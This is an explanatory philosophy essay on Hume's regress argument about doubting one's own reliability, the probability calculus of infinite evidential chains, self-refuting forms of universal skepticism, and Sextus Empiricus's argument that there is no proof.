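The formula also contains a worse mistake. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 0.8 probability that her forecaster is competent. If he is, the probability of rain is 0.9, and if he is not, it is 0.2. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.8 gives 0.72, but this leaves out the chance that he is incompetent and it rains anyway, which is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. Her credence in rain should therefore be 0.76. The product alone would be right only if it never rained after an incompetent forecast.

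In the same way, Maurice may be worse at arithmetic than he thinks and still have the right answer. He may have been lucky this time, or have made two slips that cancelled out. The correct formula, which mathematicians call the rule of total probability, includes this case:

P(A) = P(A|B) × P(B) + P(A|not-B) × P(not-B)

Hume was writing when probability theory was young, but philosophers were still making the same mistake much later. Atkinson and Peijnenburg find it in C. I. Lewis's *Mind and the World Order* (1929), where Lewis argued that nothing can be probable unless something is certain, since a series of mere probabilities would shrink to zero. Bertrand Russell used the same argument in 1948. Hans Reichenbach pointed out the missing term to him in a letter the following year, and Russell admitted the error within a month.

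### Repeating the correct rule

Suppose that at every level a judgment has a probability of 0.9 if the judgment supporting it is true, and 0.2 if it is false. Since P(not-B) is 1 − P(B), the rule becomes

P(A) = 0.9 × P(B) + 0.2 × (1 − P(B)) = 0.2 + 0.7 × P(B)

P(B) is likewise 0.2 + 0.7 × P(C). Putting this into the first formula gives

P(A) = 0.2 + (0.2 × 0.7) + 0.7² × P(C)

After n links, P(A) is the sum of two parts:

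0.2 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7ⁿ⁻¹) + 0.7ⁿ × (the probability of the last judgment)

As n grows, 0.7ⁿ shrinks towards zero, and so does the second part. The series in the first part approaches 1/(1 − 0.7), so the whole expression approaches 0.2/0.3, or two thirds. More generally, if the two conditional probabilities are *a* and *b* at every level, the limit is *b*/(1 − *a* + *b*).

The table gives Maurice's credence in his sum for chains of different lengths. In the last column, a judgment has no chance of being true when the one supporting it is false.

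| Number of links | 0.9 and 0.2, last judgment certainly true | 0.9 and 0.2, last judgment certainly false | 0.9 and 0, last judgment certainly true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.200 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.830 | 0.340 | 0.810 |
| 3 | 0.781 | 0.438 | 0.729 |
| 5 | 0.723 | 0.555 | 0.590 |
| 10 | 0.676 | 0.648 | 0.349 |
| 20 | 0.667 | 0.666 | 0.122 |
| Limit | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

The first column of results follows Hume's account. Maurice begins by taking B for granted, which gives him a credence of 0.9. Then he doubts B but takes C for granted, and his credence drops to 0.83. Every new doubt lowers it further, as Hume said. But each drop is seven tenths the size of the one before, so his credence never falls below two thirds. If he starts out convinced instead that the last judgment is false, lengthening the chain raises his credence.

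Hume's result does appear in the last column, where the missing term is zero. But it requires assuming, without any support in Hume's text, that Maurice cannot have the right answer if he has overestimated himself, and that the same is true at every higher level.

The correct rule doesn't guarantee that Maurice will keep his belief. If the two numbers were 0.9 and 0.05, the limit would be one third, and he should think that his sum is probably wrong. With the numbers Peijnenburg and Atkinson choose, 0.9 and 0.5, it would be five sixths. As one would expect, where his credence settles depends on how good his judgments are. Hume was wrong to claim that it must come to nothing however good they are.

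Lewis had doubted that anyone could show this. Reichenbach pointed out the missing term to him at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in 1951. Lewis answered that adding it would not help unless someone proved that such a regress can converge to a number other than zero. Reichenbach died in 1953 without replying. The sum above is the simplest such proof, and Atkinson and Peijnenburg extend it to chains in which the numbers differ from link to link.

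### What Hume meant by zero

If Maurice's credence in A fell to 0 on the modern scale, he would be certain that the sum is not 500,500. David Owen, one of several scholars who think that modern probability theory distorts Hume's argument, points out that this would make Hume a negative dogmatist. Hume wanted to show that Maurice would have no belief at all.

Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, shows that Hume used a different scale from the modern one. In other parts of the *Treatise*, Hume measures the strength of evidence by subtracting the unfavourable cases from the favourable ones and, in effect, dividing by the total. If fifteen cases point one way and five the other, the result is 0.5, whereas the modern probability is 0.75. If the cases are evenly balanced, the result is 0. So Hume's zero means indifference, or 0.5 on the modern scale,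 and his lowest value is −1.

This difference matters because some chains do lead to indifference. Millican contrasts a bet on a whole series of horse races with a message passed from person to person. A longer series of races should make one confident that the bet will lose, whereas a longer line of messengers should only make one stop relying on the message, which might still be true. Suppose the message is a yes or no and each messenger reverses it one time in ten. The two conditional probabilities are then 0.9 and 0.1, and the formula gives a limit of 0.5. On Hume's scale, the strength of the message falls from 1 to 0.8, then 0.64, then 0.512, and so on toward nothing.

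So simple multiplication on Hume's own scale gives the right answer in one case, and Hume may have had a case like that in mind. Elsewhere in the *Treatise* he discusses how historical testimony weakens as it passes from person to person, and he refers ahead to this argument. But Maurice's situation is different, because he still has the page with his additions on it, however many times he has wondered about his own competence, while the tenth person in a line of messengers has only what the ninth told him.

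### What fades along the chain

The influence of the last judgment in Maurice's chain does go to zero as the chain gets longer. After ten links, his credence is 0.676 if that judgment is certainly true and 0.648 if it is certainly false, so it hardly matters which. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this effect fading foundations, and it holds both for doubts about doubts and for ordinary chains of reasons.

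The far end's influence fades more slowly the more difference each link makes to the next. In one example, a bacterium has a certain trait with probability 0.99 if its mother had it and 0.02 if she did not. Over many generations the probability again approaches two thirds, but slowly. Because the two numbers differ by 0.97, an ancestor ten generations back still makes a difference of about 0.74, and one a hundred generations back makes a difference of nearly 0.05. In some exceptional chains, the difference each link makes approaches 1 so quickly that the far end's influence never disappears. In one of these, half of the far end's probability still counts however long the chain is. In the extreme case, each claim is true if and only if the next one is, and everything depends on the far end.

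This helps with the worry that an endless chain of reasons contains only conditions, like the endless queue with no money in it. When reasons only make a claim probable, the claim has some chance of being true even if the reason for it is false, as if everyone in the queue had a few coins of their own. The coins add up to a definite amount, and nobody at the back has to supply it. Infinitists can therefore explain how an endless chain could fix a probability. This also helps someone who stops after a few reasons, because she can sometimes work out that any further reason would change her credence very little.

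The calculation assumes the conditional probabilities, 0.9 and 0.2, at every step. Nicholas Rescher objected that these cannot be basic, because a conditional probability is by definition a ratio of unconditional ones. Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that many philosophers, including Rudolf Carnap and Karl Popper, treat conditional probabilities as the more basic kind. They add that one can question these numbers in turn and support them with further chains. Unlike the numbers in a fairy tale about an inherited power to turn princes into frogs, the probabilities in the bacteria example come from experiments in which people count how many daughters of mothers with the trait also have it.

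They concede that none of this will convince a confirmed skeptic, and it should not. A follower of Agrippa will ask why anyone should trust the experiments, and the mathematics gives no reason to. The reply is stronger against Hume, because he tells Maurice to consult his past successes and failures and raises no doubt here about memory or records. Anyone who allows Maurice that history cannot object when he uses it to estimate how often he is right. It is much less clear that Maurice has any such history for his judgments about his judgments about his judgments. Millican objects that formulas of this kind assume, at every level, numbers that nobody has, and give no reason for going up the levels at all.

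### Is there any obligation to keep going?

Reid objected that if Maurice examines his own reliability and reaches a favourable verdict, this ought to strengthen his confidence in the sum, not weaken it as Hume thought. Under the correct rule, both men seem to have been partly right. If Maurice starts by taking his reliability for granted, which is the only case Hume considers, a verdict that B is only 90 per cent probable lowers his credence in the sum from 0.9 to 0.83. If he starts with no idea whether B is true, and gives it a probability of 0.5, the same verdict raises his credence in the sum from 0.55 to 0.83.

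A further doubt need not be a reason for lower confidence either. Millican (2024), in *Oxford Lectures on David Hume, 2024-25*, asks why someone who suspects that his estimate of his own reliability is wrong should assume that it is too high, when it could just as well be too low. According to Ressler (2007), in *Seven Theses Concerning Hume's Skepticism with Regard to Reason*, Mikael Karlsson had already observed that the argument works only if people err mostly towards overconfidence. Many people no doubt do, but one would have to establish this, and someone who knew it could make a single correction for it.

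Millican thinks the argument fails at an earlier point. In his example, he solves a quadratic equation and gets *x* = 16. A wrong answer will cost him $1,000, and someone offers to insure him against the loss. To decide what the insurance is worth, he checks his record with such equations and finds that he was right 95 per cent of the time. He should then be willing to pay up to 5 per cent of $1,000, or $50. So far he has done what Hume recommends, and with good reason.

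Now he wonders whether 95 per cent is correct. He should go back to the records and count again. If he gets the same figure, he has some reassurance, and if he gets 97 per cent, he should count once more. He does not need to assess his general ability to assess his own reliability. In unusual circumstances he should, for example if he had made many such estimates before and later learned from an independent source that they were always three percentage points too high. He should then lower the figure to 92 per cent, which would make the insurance worth $80. But he can do this only because he has new information about his earlier estimates.

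Even then, he has no reason to change his answer to the equation. At 92 per cent, 16 is still more than ten times as likely as any other number. At the next level, he would have to judge how well he assesses his estimates of his own reliability, and he almost certainly has no record of that. Hume thinks reason obliges him to continue anyway. Millican finds nothing in the text to support this obligation except the words "and so on". He also argues against it using Hume's own method. If people should judge a way of reasoning by its results, endless self-examination does badly, because it confuses people and distracts them from problems they can solve.

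Reid had similarly suggested that a person who suspects his first judgment should look again, carefully and coolly, at the evidence for it. Maurice can easily do this by pairing 1 with 1,000, 2 with 999 and so on, which gives 500 pairs that each add up to 1,001, and so 500,500 again. This check raises his confidence far more than any estimate of his skill at estimating.

Millican reports that William Morris, defending Hume, calls it "sheer dogmatism" to stop after the first assessment unless one can show that such assessments are infallible. Henry Allison, another defender, says that a fallible but fully responsible reasoner would find no principled place to stop. They have a point, because the second assessment is as fallible as the first. But one can stop without claiming infallibility. Maurice can admit that his estimate may be off in either direction by some unknown amount. If he knows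 nothing more than that, he can't work out a new estimate from it, so the point where he has no further evidence is a principled place to stop.

Other defenders, including Owen and Jonathan Bennett, suggest that each doubt widens the margin of error. Maurice might begin with 90 per cent, retreat to "between 80 and 100", and end with a range so wide that it is uninformative. Millican replies that Hume thought of a belief as an idea with a definite degree of liveliness, which rules out a range, and that nobody has worked the proposal out in detail. Whether or not Hume meant it, the proposal is probably the most natural way to express the worry. But a margin of error need not grow without limit. Suppose Maurice knows only that the first conditional probability lies between 0.85 and 0.95 at every level, and the second between 0.1 and 0.3. By a formula that Atkinson and Peijnenburg give for such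 cases, his credence in an endless chain must lie between 0.4 and about 0.86, a range that may be too wide for belief but still excludes a good deal.

Ressler defends the regress without using numbers. He thinks Hume has in mind a series of checks. Maurice checks his addition, then checks the check, and since each check is fallible, each weakens the evidence from the one before. Ressler leaves open whether this would reduce the evidence to nothing, but there is good reason to think it would not. If Maurice adds the numbers three times and gets the same total, he has more evidence than if he had added them once. Hume makes the same point at the start of the section, where the mathematician's confidence grows every time he goes over his proof.

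Francis Dauer and Don Garrett offer another reading, in which Hume requires, for every judgment, a further judgment that the first one is in order. Millican grants that this may give the argument its best chance, since a weakness anywhere in the series would then plausibly affect everything below it. But this reading makes Hume's argument very close to Agrippa's regress. The argument no longer starts from the ordinary fact that people make mistakes, and it faces the same question as the regress about why anyone should accept the demand for a further judgment.

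### Why belief survives, according to Hume

Hume did not accept the conclusion. He wrote that neither he nor anyone else had ever sincerely and constantly held it, because people can no more stop judging than they can stop breathing. His explanation is psychological. After the first or second round of self-examination, the effort becomes unnatural and the ideas grow faint, so further arguments have little effect even though they follow the same principles as the earlier ones. He compares this to a tragedy whose heroes are witty about their misfortunes, which fails to move the audience because they have to think too hard.

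Hume used this argument to support his theory that belief is more a matter of feeling than of thought. If believing were only a matter of weighing arguments, he says, this one would have destroyed every belief, and it has not. Some scholars conclude that he never endorsed the regress and meant only to refute a rival theory by showing that it leads to an absurd conclusion. Ressler accepts a version of this reading. When Hume says that one can "find no error" in the argument, Ressler takes him to mean no error if the rival theory is true.

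Even on that reading, Hume needs the regress to be good reasoning. Millican points out that the fact that we still have beliefs counts against the rival theory only if someone who followed their reasons would end up with none. If reason never required Maurice to go beyond the second level, then a perfectly rational Maurice would also have stopped there and kept his belief in the sum. We could then explain why he still has it without a special theory of belief or any weakness of the imagination.

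Hume may have come to see this. He left the argument out of the *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), where he recommended reviewing one's conclusions frequently but did not mention reviewing those reviews. Millican suggests that he discovered the flaw when he tried to find examples, which are common in the *Enquiry* but rare in the *Treatise*. David Raynor suggests instead that Hume's friend Richard Price, who later criticised the argument in print, talked him out of it. Hume never explained why he dropped it.

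## Does the claim that nothing should be believed refute itself?

Suppose a skeptic repaired Agrippa's regress argument, or Hume's, and told Ana that she should therefore believe nothing. She could ask whether she should believe that. If he says yes, there is at least one thing she should believe. If he says no, she may ask why he made the claim. Philosophers have used replies like hers since antiquity. How much these replies settle depends on exactly what the skeptic claimed and on what it is for a claim to refute itself, though many people consider them decisive.

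### Four kinds of self-refutation

Luca Castagnoli, a historian of ancient philosophy, distinguishes four kinds of self-refutation, using terms from J. L. Mackie, John Passmore and Myles Burnyeat. *Ancient Self-refutation* (2011), a review of his book of the same title, explains them.

In pragmatic self-refutation, the way someone presents a claim conflicts with the claim. A man who shouts "I am not shouting" refutes himself, but he could have whispered the same words truly. In absolute self-refutation, the content of the claim contradicts itself, however anyone presents it. If Socrates claims to know that he knows nothing, he contradicts himself, because he would then know something.

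A claim is operationally self-refuting when asserting anything commits the speaker to something the claim denies. Anyone who seriously asserts something presents himself as believing it, so nobody can coherently assert "I believe nothing". Ad hominem self-refutation depends on a further admission by the speaker. For example, Sextus describes people who deny that anything has a cause. If reasons are a kind of cause, these people contradict themselves once they admit that they have reasons for their denial.

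Only absolute self-refutation rules a claim out altogether. The legal philosopher John Finnis thought that operational self-refutation does too, because anyone who asserts the claim creates the facts that make it false. Brandon (1982), in *Quantifiers and the Pursuit of Truth*, replies that these facts exist only while somebody is asserting the claim. For example, Descartes could never coherently say that he was not thinking, but now that he is dead, it is certainly true that he is not thinking.

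A skeptic might put his position in at least five ways, and they run into different trouble.

| Claim | Source of the conflict | Kind | Can it be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nothing is true" | The claim itself | Absolute | No, on ordinary assumptions about truth |
| "Nothing is known" | Claiming to know it | Absolute | Yes, but then nobody knows it |
| "No belief is justified" | Claiming to be justified in believing it | Operational, if asserting something implies having justification for it | Yes, but then nobody justifiably believes it |
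| "One should believe nothing" | Believing it | Pragmatic | Yes, but only people who do not believe it can obey it |
| "I suspend judgment on everything" | Sincerely asserting it | Operational | Yes, if the speaker does not believe it |

### Truth and knowledge

If the claim "nothing is true" is true, then at least one thing is true, so the claim is false. Mackie also gave a second proof, which supposes only that nothing is true. If snow is white, then it is true that snow is white. Likewise, if nothing is true, then it is true that nothing is true, so something is true.

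Castagnoli, in *«Everything is True», «Everything is False»*, thinks the second proof is too easy. It assumes that whatever is so is also true, and someone who denies all truth would deny that too. He compares the claim that nothing is true to a sheet of paper on which someone has written only that all the writing on it is gone. Those words can't be true while they are there, but somebody could still erase them and leave the sheet blank. Similarly, if truth belongs to sentences, a universe without sentences would contain no true ones. And if every other sentence were false, "no sentence is true" would be paradoxical rather than false. If it were true, it would be false, and if it were false, some sentence would have to be true, but all the others are false.

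These are fair points about the proof, but they do not help anyone who accepts that "snow is white" is true, since "nothing is true" is then false. A universal skeptic does not need to claim that nothing is true. He thinks Ana has no good reason to expect rain on Tuesday, but it may still rain.

"Nothing is known" is less vulnerable to self-refutation, because it leads to a contradiction only when somebody claims to know it. Knowledge requires truth, so if John knew that nobody knows anything, it would be true that nobody knows anything, and John would not know it either. Nobody can therefore know that nothing is known, but it could still be true. Before there was life on Earth, nobody here knew anything, and this was true even though nobody was here to know it. Someone who holds this view today can even claim to have good reasons for it, because a belief can be justified without being knowledge.

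### "No belief is justified"

The universal skeptic cannot claim good reasons for his view, because if no belief is justified, his belief in skepticism is not justified either. But this does not make skepticism false. On an island where people form all their beliefs by tossing coins, an islander might toss a coin to decide whether any belief on the island is justified. If it lands tails and he concludes that none is, he is right but has no justification for thinking so.

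Someone might be justified in believing that no belief is justified, since a justified belief can be false and an ingenious enough argument might mislead a careful reader. But that reader's belief would then be a counterexample to its own content. So a belief in universal skepticism can be true or justified, but not both.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reaches a similar result from a slightly different thesis, that suspending judgment is the only justified attitude towards any claim. The skeptic then has to suspend judgment about this thesis too, but to derive a contradiction, a critic also needs the principle that anyone committed to a claim is committed to the view that believing it is justified. A skeptic committed to his thesis would then have to hold both that believing it is justified and that it is not. He can reply that he suspends judgment about the principle as well.

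The principle is quite plausible as an account of what people do when they put forward a view. If a man tells Ana that it will rain and adds that there is no justification for believing it, she will ask why he is telling her. But the principle concerns what a person commits himself to by holding a thesis, so it cannot show that the skeptic's thesis is false, only that he should not commit himself to it.

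### A logic in which every justified belief is false

One can check the consistency of such positions formally. Lengyel and St-Pierre (2012), in *Denial Logic*, describe an agent whose justified beliefs are all false, an idea they took from online disputes about global warming. They write *t*:P for "*t* is a justification for P", and add to a standard logic of justification the axiom

*t*:P → ¬P

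which means that if the agent has a justification for P, then P is false. (They also add a rule that lets him combine two justified beliefs into one.) A brain in a vat might be like this about its surroundings, if its experience justified it in believing that it had hands, was walking outside and could hear a phone.

The agent can be justified in believing contradictions, which are false, but not in believing any truth of logic. He can never have justifications for both "if P then Q" and P, because both would have to be false, and "if P then Q" is false only if P is true. So he is never in a position to infer Q from them.

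He also cannot have a justification for the axiom that describes him. Suppose he had one, *s*, so that *s*:(*t*:P → ¬P). By the axiom, whatever he has a justification for is false, so *t*:P → ¬P, which is the axiom itself, is false. The system is therefore consistent, but adding the assumption that he is justified in believing the axiom makes it inconsistent.

This agent does not yet match a universal skeptic's view of people, because he may have many justified beliefs, all of them false. But Lengyel and St-Pierre also point out what they call trivial models, in which nothing justifies anything. The axiom holds there by default, since there are no justified beliefs for it to apply to. Every statement of the form "*t* does not justify P" is true in such a model, and none of these statements has a justification. Their language cannot express "nothing justifies anything" in a single formula,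 but the individual denials are all true together.

The trivial models are about as simple as models can be, and one could construct them without the new axiom. They show that "no belief is justified" involves no contradiction. But many absurd stories are also free of contradiction, so this is no reason to think that anyone actually lacks justified beliefs.

### A rule and a report

Anyone who believes the rule "One should believe nothing" breaks it. The rule is like a poster that reads "Post no bills", which breaks its own rule even though that rule may be a good one for the wall. People who have never seen the poster obey it if they put nothing up, and someone with no beliefs at all, perhaps a newborn baby, obeys the skeptic's rule in the same way. It is hard to see how an adult could set out to follow the skeptic's rule, because he would have to believe that this was the rule, or at least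 that some step would bring him closer to obeying it. If he arranged to lose all his beliefs through some future surgery, he would then obey the rule, but no longer because he accepted it.

Aristotle had a similar argument about philosophy. As Castagnoli reconstructs it, a person who holds that one must not philosophise has to give reasons for this choice of life, and giving such reasons is already philosophising. This works well against anyone who answers Aristotle. It does not work against someone who does something else instead of arguing, and it does not show that he ought to have argued.

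Someone who says "I suspend judgment on everything" is reporting her own state of mind, and "everything" must mean every question she considers. One of these questions may be whether she is suspending judgment on everything. If she believes that she is, she has not suspended judgment on that question, so her belief is false.

Chevarie-Cossette (2018), in *Self-Defeating Beliefs and Misleading Reasons*, distinguishes two cases. If Tommy believes that he has no beliefs, his believing it makes it false. If he believes that he will have acquired no justified belief by the end of the day, he may be right, but then this belief is not justified either. Believing "I suspend judgment on everything" has the first problem, and believing "no belief is justified" has the second.

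If Ana neither believes nor disbelieves anything, her neighbour can still truly say so. Ana could also consider whether she suspends judgment on everything, and settle on neither answer. That state of mind would be peculiar but not contradictory. Her difficulty would be telling anyone about it without expressing a belief. Sextus claimed to avoid this by reporting only how things appeared to him.

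The philosopher G. E. Moore gave a more ordinary example, "It is raining and I do not believe it". If Ana is indoors with the curtains drawn, both halves may well be true, but she cannot sensibly assert them together. Her neighbour can sensibly say "It is raining and Ana does not believe it", and the next day Ana can say that it was raining and she did not believe it. Universal skepticism resembles Moore's sentence in that its content is consistent but believing it is improper. Changing the speaker does not help here, though, because if no belief is justified, nobody can ever be justified in saying so, about himself or anyone else.

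### Losing the argument without being wrong

Castagnoli argues that ancient self-refutation arguments nearly always aim to silence an opponent rather than to prove his view false. One of the earliest may be in the *Dissoi Logoi*, an anonymous Greek work usually dated to around 400 BCE. The argument opposes the view that every statement is both true and false. The author proposes asking people who hold this view whether their own statement is true or false. If they answer "false", they give it up. If they answer "true", their view commits them to saying that it is also false. Either way they lose the debate, but the author does not conclude that their view is false.

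Modern readers have often supplied that conclusion for him. Castagnoli thinks they should not, because the text is about what people must concede when they answer, and conceding that a claim is false does not generally make it false. He adds that silencing someone can be valuable when one's own position is already accepted and only needs defending. Ana is in this situation, since she began with many beliefs and the skeptic wants her to give them up. If he cannot tell her why she should without claiming some justification himself, she does not need to prove him wrong before she goes on expecting rain.

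Castagnoli also warns that these arguments usually add assumptions about truth, assertion or debate to what the opponent has said, and an opponent with radical views may reject those too. If he rejects enough of them, people will stop treating him as a participant in the discussion, but again this doesn't show that he is mistaken.

### A sentence about its own proof

*Radical Logical Skepticism* (Smith and Stocks, 2026) tries to use self-reference to support skepticism. Its argument begins with the sentence "This sentence is unprovable by any method whatsoever", which it calls S. It counts anything that could establish a truth as a method, including perception, testimony, divine revelation and the word of an alien superintelligence.

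1. Suppose some method proves S. Then S is true, so no method proves it. This is a contradiction, so no method proves S.
2. But that is exactly what S asserts, so the reasoning in step 1 has just proved S. This is a contradiction too.

They conclude that the idea of proof in general is incoherent, that no statement is provably true in any absolute sense, and that mathematics and science are only useful local practices.

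The contradiction depends on an unrestricted notion of proof. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel constructed, for a given formal system, a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not provable in this system". If the system is consistent, the sentence is unprovable in it and therefore true. People can establish this without contradiction because they reason from outside the system. Smith and Stocks rule out reasoning from outside, since they count any reasoning about S as one more method. A natural response is that there is no collection of all methods that also includes all reasoning about that collection, just as, according to most mathematicians, there is no set of all sets.

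Smith and Stocks answer that anyone who imposes such a restriction needs a method to justify it, and that this method also falls under "any method whatsoever". But that assumes the all-inclusive collection that the critic says does not exist. If they mean only that the critic must give a reason for the restriction, and then a reason for that reason, they are repeating Agrippa's regress, and S adds nothing to it.

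Another weakness in the first half of the argument is the step from "some method proves S" to "S is true". This step is fine for mathematical proof, but testimony and perception can support a falsehood. If such fallible methods count, one of them might support S even though S is false, and no contradiction follows. If only methods that guarantee truth count, the argument concerns conclusive proof, and fallibilists already hold most of their beliefs without it. One could rebuild the puzzle for justified belief, but only with extra principles, such as the principle that a person who is justified in believing something is always justified in believing that she is justified.

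A paradox about a general notion need not undermine every ordinary use of it. Logicians have puzzled over "This sentence is false" for more than two thousand years, but few have concluded that no sentence is true.

Smith and Stocks accept that a skeptic cannot coherently assert "We should believe nothing", or even that S proves skepticism. They answer the objection that their argument undermines itself by saying that its conclusion applies to the argument too. This is candid, but if nothing justifies their conclusion, it is hard to see why a reader should prefer it to the view that one of their assumptions is wrong.

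### What is an unbelievable truth worth?

Bart Streumer, whose work Chevarie-Cossette discusses, defends an error theory on which there are no reasons at all, for belief or for action. He agrees that if the theory is true, there is no reason to believe it. But he thinks this point can persuade people that they have no reason to believe the theory only if they already believe it. He thinks they have no reason to believe it because they are psychologically unable to, and that they should try to come close to believing it, for example by believing different parts of it at different times.

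Chevarie-Cossette replies that people who follow the argument know that any reason they might have for the theory would be misleading, because if they have such a reason, then reasons exist and the theory is false. It is like dealing with an informant who either works for the enemy or has no information. Nobody needs to find out which before deciding not to rely on him, and there is no point in coming close to relying on him either.

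One might object that misleading evidence still gives some reason for belief. In one of Chevarie-Cossette's examples, Mike reads a headline about floods in Hackney and then learns from the BBC's website that the weather there is sunny. The headline still seems to give him some reason to believe there are floods, though the BBC's report outweighs it, and it would matter again if he learned that the BBC's staff had been taking hallucinogens. Chevarie-Cossette is willing to grant, if necessary, that such reasons exist but are insufficient. But no discovery could make a reason for the error theory matter again in this way, because every new argument for the theory would also be misleading.

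The same reasoning applies to universal skepticism. Ana can see that if an argument justified her in believing that no belief is justified, its conclusion would be false. So she should not accept the conclusion, however good the argument looks. The skeptic may object that by his standards she is not entitled to this reasoning, but she has no reason to adopt his standards until he gives her one.

This does not tell her where his argument goes wrong. If the premises of Agrippa's trilemma all seem true to her, she still has to find one to give up, so the trilemma is valuable to her as a puzzle. The skeptic would gain much less from the truth of universal skepticism, because he could not rationally believe it or offer anyone a good reason to accept it. If he happened to be right, it would be by chance, like the islander with the coin.

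Unger was prepared to accept nearly all of this. Carrier's *Skepticism Disarmed* (2020) describes how Unger moved in *Ignorance* from the claim that nobody knows anything about the external world, to the claim that people know hardly anything at all, to the claim that nobody knows anything. He ended by denying that there are any reasons, beliefs or statements. If there are no statements or beliefs, then his book did not state this conclusion and no reader has ever agreed with it. Unger kept his position despite this consequence, and proposed a radical departure from our present language and ways of thinking about knowledge.

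His position is hard to refute because he has already conceded what a critic would try to make him admit. But readers have to assess the proposal in the language they have now, using what they take to be reasons. If his argument persuades them, they are treating its premises as reasons to conclude that they have no reasons.

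## Can a skeptic argue without believing the premises?

Someone who argues that Ana should believe nothing seems to need some beliefs himself, such as that his premises are true and that his conclusion follows from them. Sextus Empiricus denied that he needed any. He defends himself most fully at the end of *Against the Logicians* (2005 translation), the most detailed examination of knowledge and logic that survives from any ancient skeptic. After arguing at length that there is no such thing as proof, he imagines his opponents asking whether that argument is itself a proof.

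### A proof that there are no proofs

The skeptic's opponents think he loses whether he merely asserts that there is no proof or argues for it. If he merely asserts it, someone else can assert the opposite with equal right. If he argues for it and his argument is a proof, then at least one proof exists. If his argument is not a proof, nobody has to be persuaded by it.

But an argument can be persuasive without being a proof. The Stoics defined a proof as a conclusive argument with true premises that reveal something non-evident. Most good reasons, such as Ana's falling barometer, are not proofs in this sense. Sextus could have relied on this distinction alone, but he first answers his opponents on their own terms by asking what they would say about his argument.

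If the skeptic's opponents say that the argument against proof is not itself a proof, then it does not settle whether proofs exist, because a failed argument for a claim does not establish the opposite. So they should suspend judgment. If they say that it is a proof, then its conclusion must be true, and its conclusion is that there are no proofs. Anyone who calls it a proof in order to show that proofs exist must therefore also accept that none exist.

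Sextus has a clever reply to people who call the argument a proof, but they can easily escape it. If the argument is a proof, then there are no proofs, so it is not a proof. An assumption that implies its own denial is false, so they should say that the argument is not a proof and must contain a fault. That leaves Sextus with only his other reply, which works on people who have no other evidence about whether proofs exist. It should not persuade a geometer who has just followed Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes.

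Sextus also says that the argument against proof persuades skeptics for the moment, but that they do not know whether it will continue to, because human thought is changeable. They find the arguments in favour of proof strong too, so they side with neither, and Sextus does not assert even that his own argument is good.

The ancient critic Aristocles, whom Eusebius quotes in *Praeparatio Evangelica* (1903 translation), objected that skeptics are offering a proof when they pile up examples of how animals, customs and the senses differ. He argued that if they assent to the proof, they have an opinion, and if they disbelieve it, nobody else should pay attention to it. Aristocles overlooks the possibility that they neither believe nor disbelieve it. He is also too quick to conclude that nobody should pay attention, since a listener may find the examples convincing whatever the speaker thinks of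 them.

### The purgative and the ladder

Sextus's opponents object that a proof that there are no proofs refutes itself. He first answers that this proof may be an exception. When people call Zeus the father of gods and men, they do not mean that he is his own father, and "there are no proofs" could likewise mean that there are none except this one. That claim would be consistent, but Sextus objects to the very idea of a conclusive argument, so he would have to explain why his objections do not apply to his own.

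His other answer is that even if the argument that there are no proofs refutes itself, this does not show that proofs exist. He compares the argument to a fire that burns up the wood and then goes out, and to a purgative drug that drives fluids out of the body and leaves with them. A skeptic can also discard the argument after using it, as a man can kick away a ladder after climbing to a high place.

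Aristocles objected that the drug leaves the body, whereas the argument must stay in the mind because nothing else keeps the skeptic from assenting. One could answer that a patient stays well after the drug has gone, and that a man who has heard enough clever arguments on both sides may permanently lose the urge to take sides. But then the arguments have only caused his state of mind. If Ana asks him why she should stay undecided about the rain, he can use the same arguments to try to put her in that state, but he can't give her a reason to be in it. The ladder comparison doesn't solve this problem, because a conclusion still depends on its premises after someone has reached it, whereas a man on a roof no longer needs the ladder he climbed.

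Ziemińska (2014), in *Pragmatyczna niespójność sceptycyzmu Sekstusa Empiryka*, replies to three recent defences of Sextus. The first is that he asserts his views only weakly, but she argues that his texts do not allow even weak assertion. The second is that he practises skepticism without asserting anything, and she replies that such a practice cannot explain what makes skeptical arguments rational. The third is that his skepticism is a process that develops over time, but she thinks a skeptic who develops in this way has to accept that he refutes himself. Her second reply is the hardest to answer, for the same reason that the purgative fails to give Ana a reason.

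### Does Sextus accept that he refutes himself?

Mark McPherran thinks the skeptic gladly accepts that his argument against proof refutes itself. On his reading, the argument first persuades the skeptic, who later sees that it undermines itself and ends up committed to neither side. Because this happens in stages, the skeptic never believes at the same time that the argument is a sound proof and that it is not.

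Luca Castagnoli thinks Sextus escapes the charge. He holds that Sextus accepts only that his argument removes itself, which commits him to nothing, whereas defending a claim that refutes itself would commit him to its opposite. Castagnoli adds that the argument removes itself only from the list of proofs. It can still be persuasive, so something remains in the skeptic's mind, which partly answers Aristocles. Castagnoli's reading also fits the text better, since Sextus says that the argument does not confirm that proofs exist by removing itself.

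Stefan Sienkiewicz accepts Castagnoli's distinction but questions two assumptions that Castagnoli and McPherran share. One is that Sextus answers the dilemma by his usual method of setting equally strong arguments against each other. If his opponents say that his argument is not a proof, they have only one failed argument before them. A person with nothing else to go on should then believe neither side, but not because opposing arguments are equally strong. (The manuscripts contain too many negations at this point, and the scholars' readings depend partly on which ones they delete.) If his opponents say that his argument is a proof, Sextus undermines that premise instead of offering a rival argument, because if there are no proofs, his argument is not one.

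The other assumption is that the argument that removes itself is Sextus's original case against proof. Sienkiewicz points out that Sextus never called that case a proof, so he could simply have ignored the objection. The objection is more serious if it concerns his argument about that case, namely that if the case is a proof, its conclusion is true, and so there are no proofs. This argument does look like a proof. But if it removes itself too, an opponent can ask about the reasoning that shows this, and then about the reasoning behind that. Sienkiewicz grants that there will always be another ladder, but thinks the skeptic will be content to keep climbing them and kicking them over.

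Sextus may not need to accept any proof in order to argue against proof. The argument that looks like a demonstration has two premises, that the case against proof is a proof and that a proof has a true conclusion. His opponents supply both, the first as a supposition in their own dilemma and the second as part of their definition of proof. Sextus only has to point out what follows, and he can do that without believing either premise.

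### Borrowed premises

A lawyer can cross-examine a witness in the same way. If the witness says that he was at home all evening and that he was across town at nine watching a fire, the lawyer can show that part of his story is false without having a view about where he was. Hume thought skeptics had to argue like this. He pictured reason as a ruler whose enemy must "take shelter under her protection", because the enemy can attack her only with rational arguments, which get their authority from reason itself.

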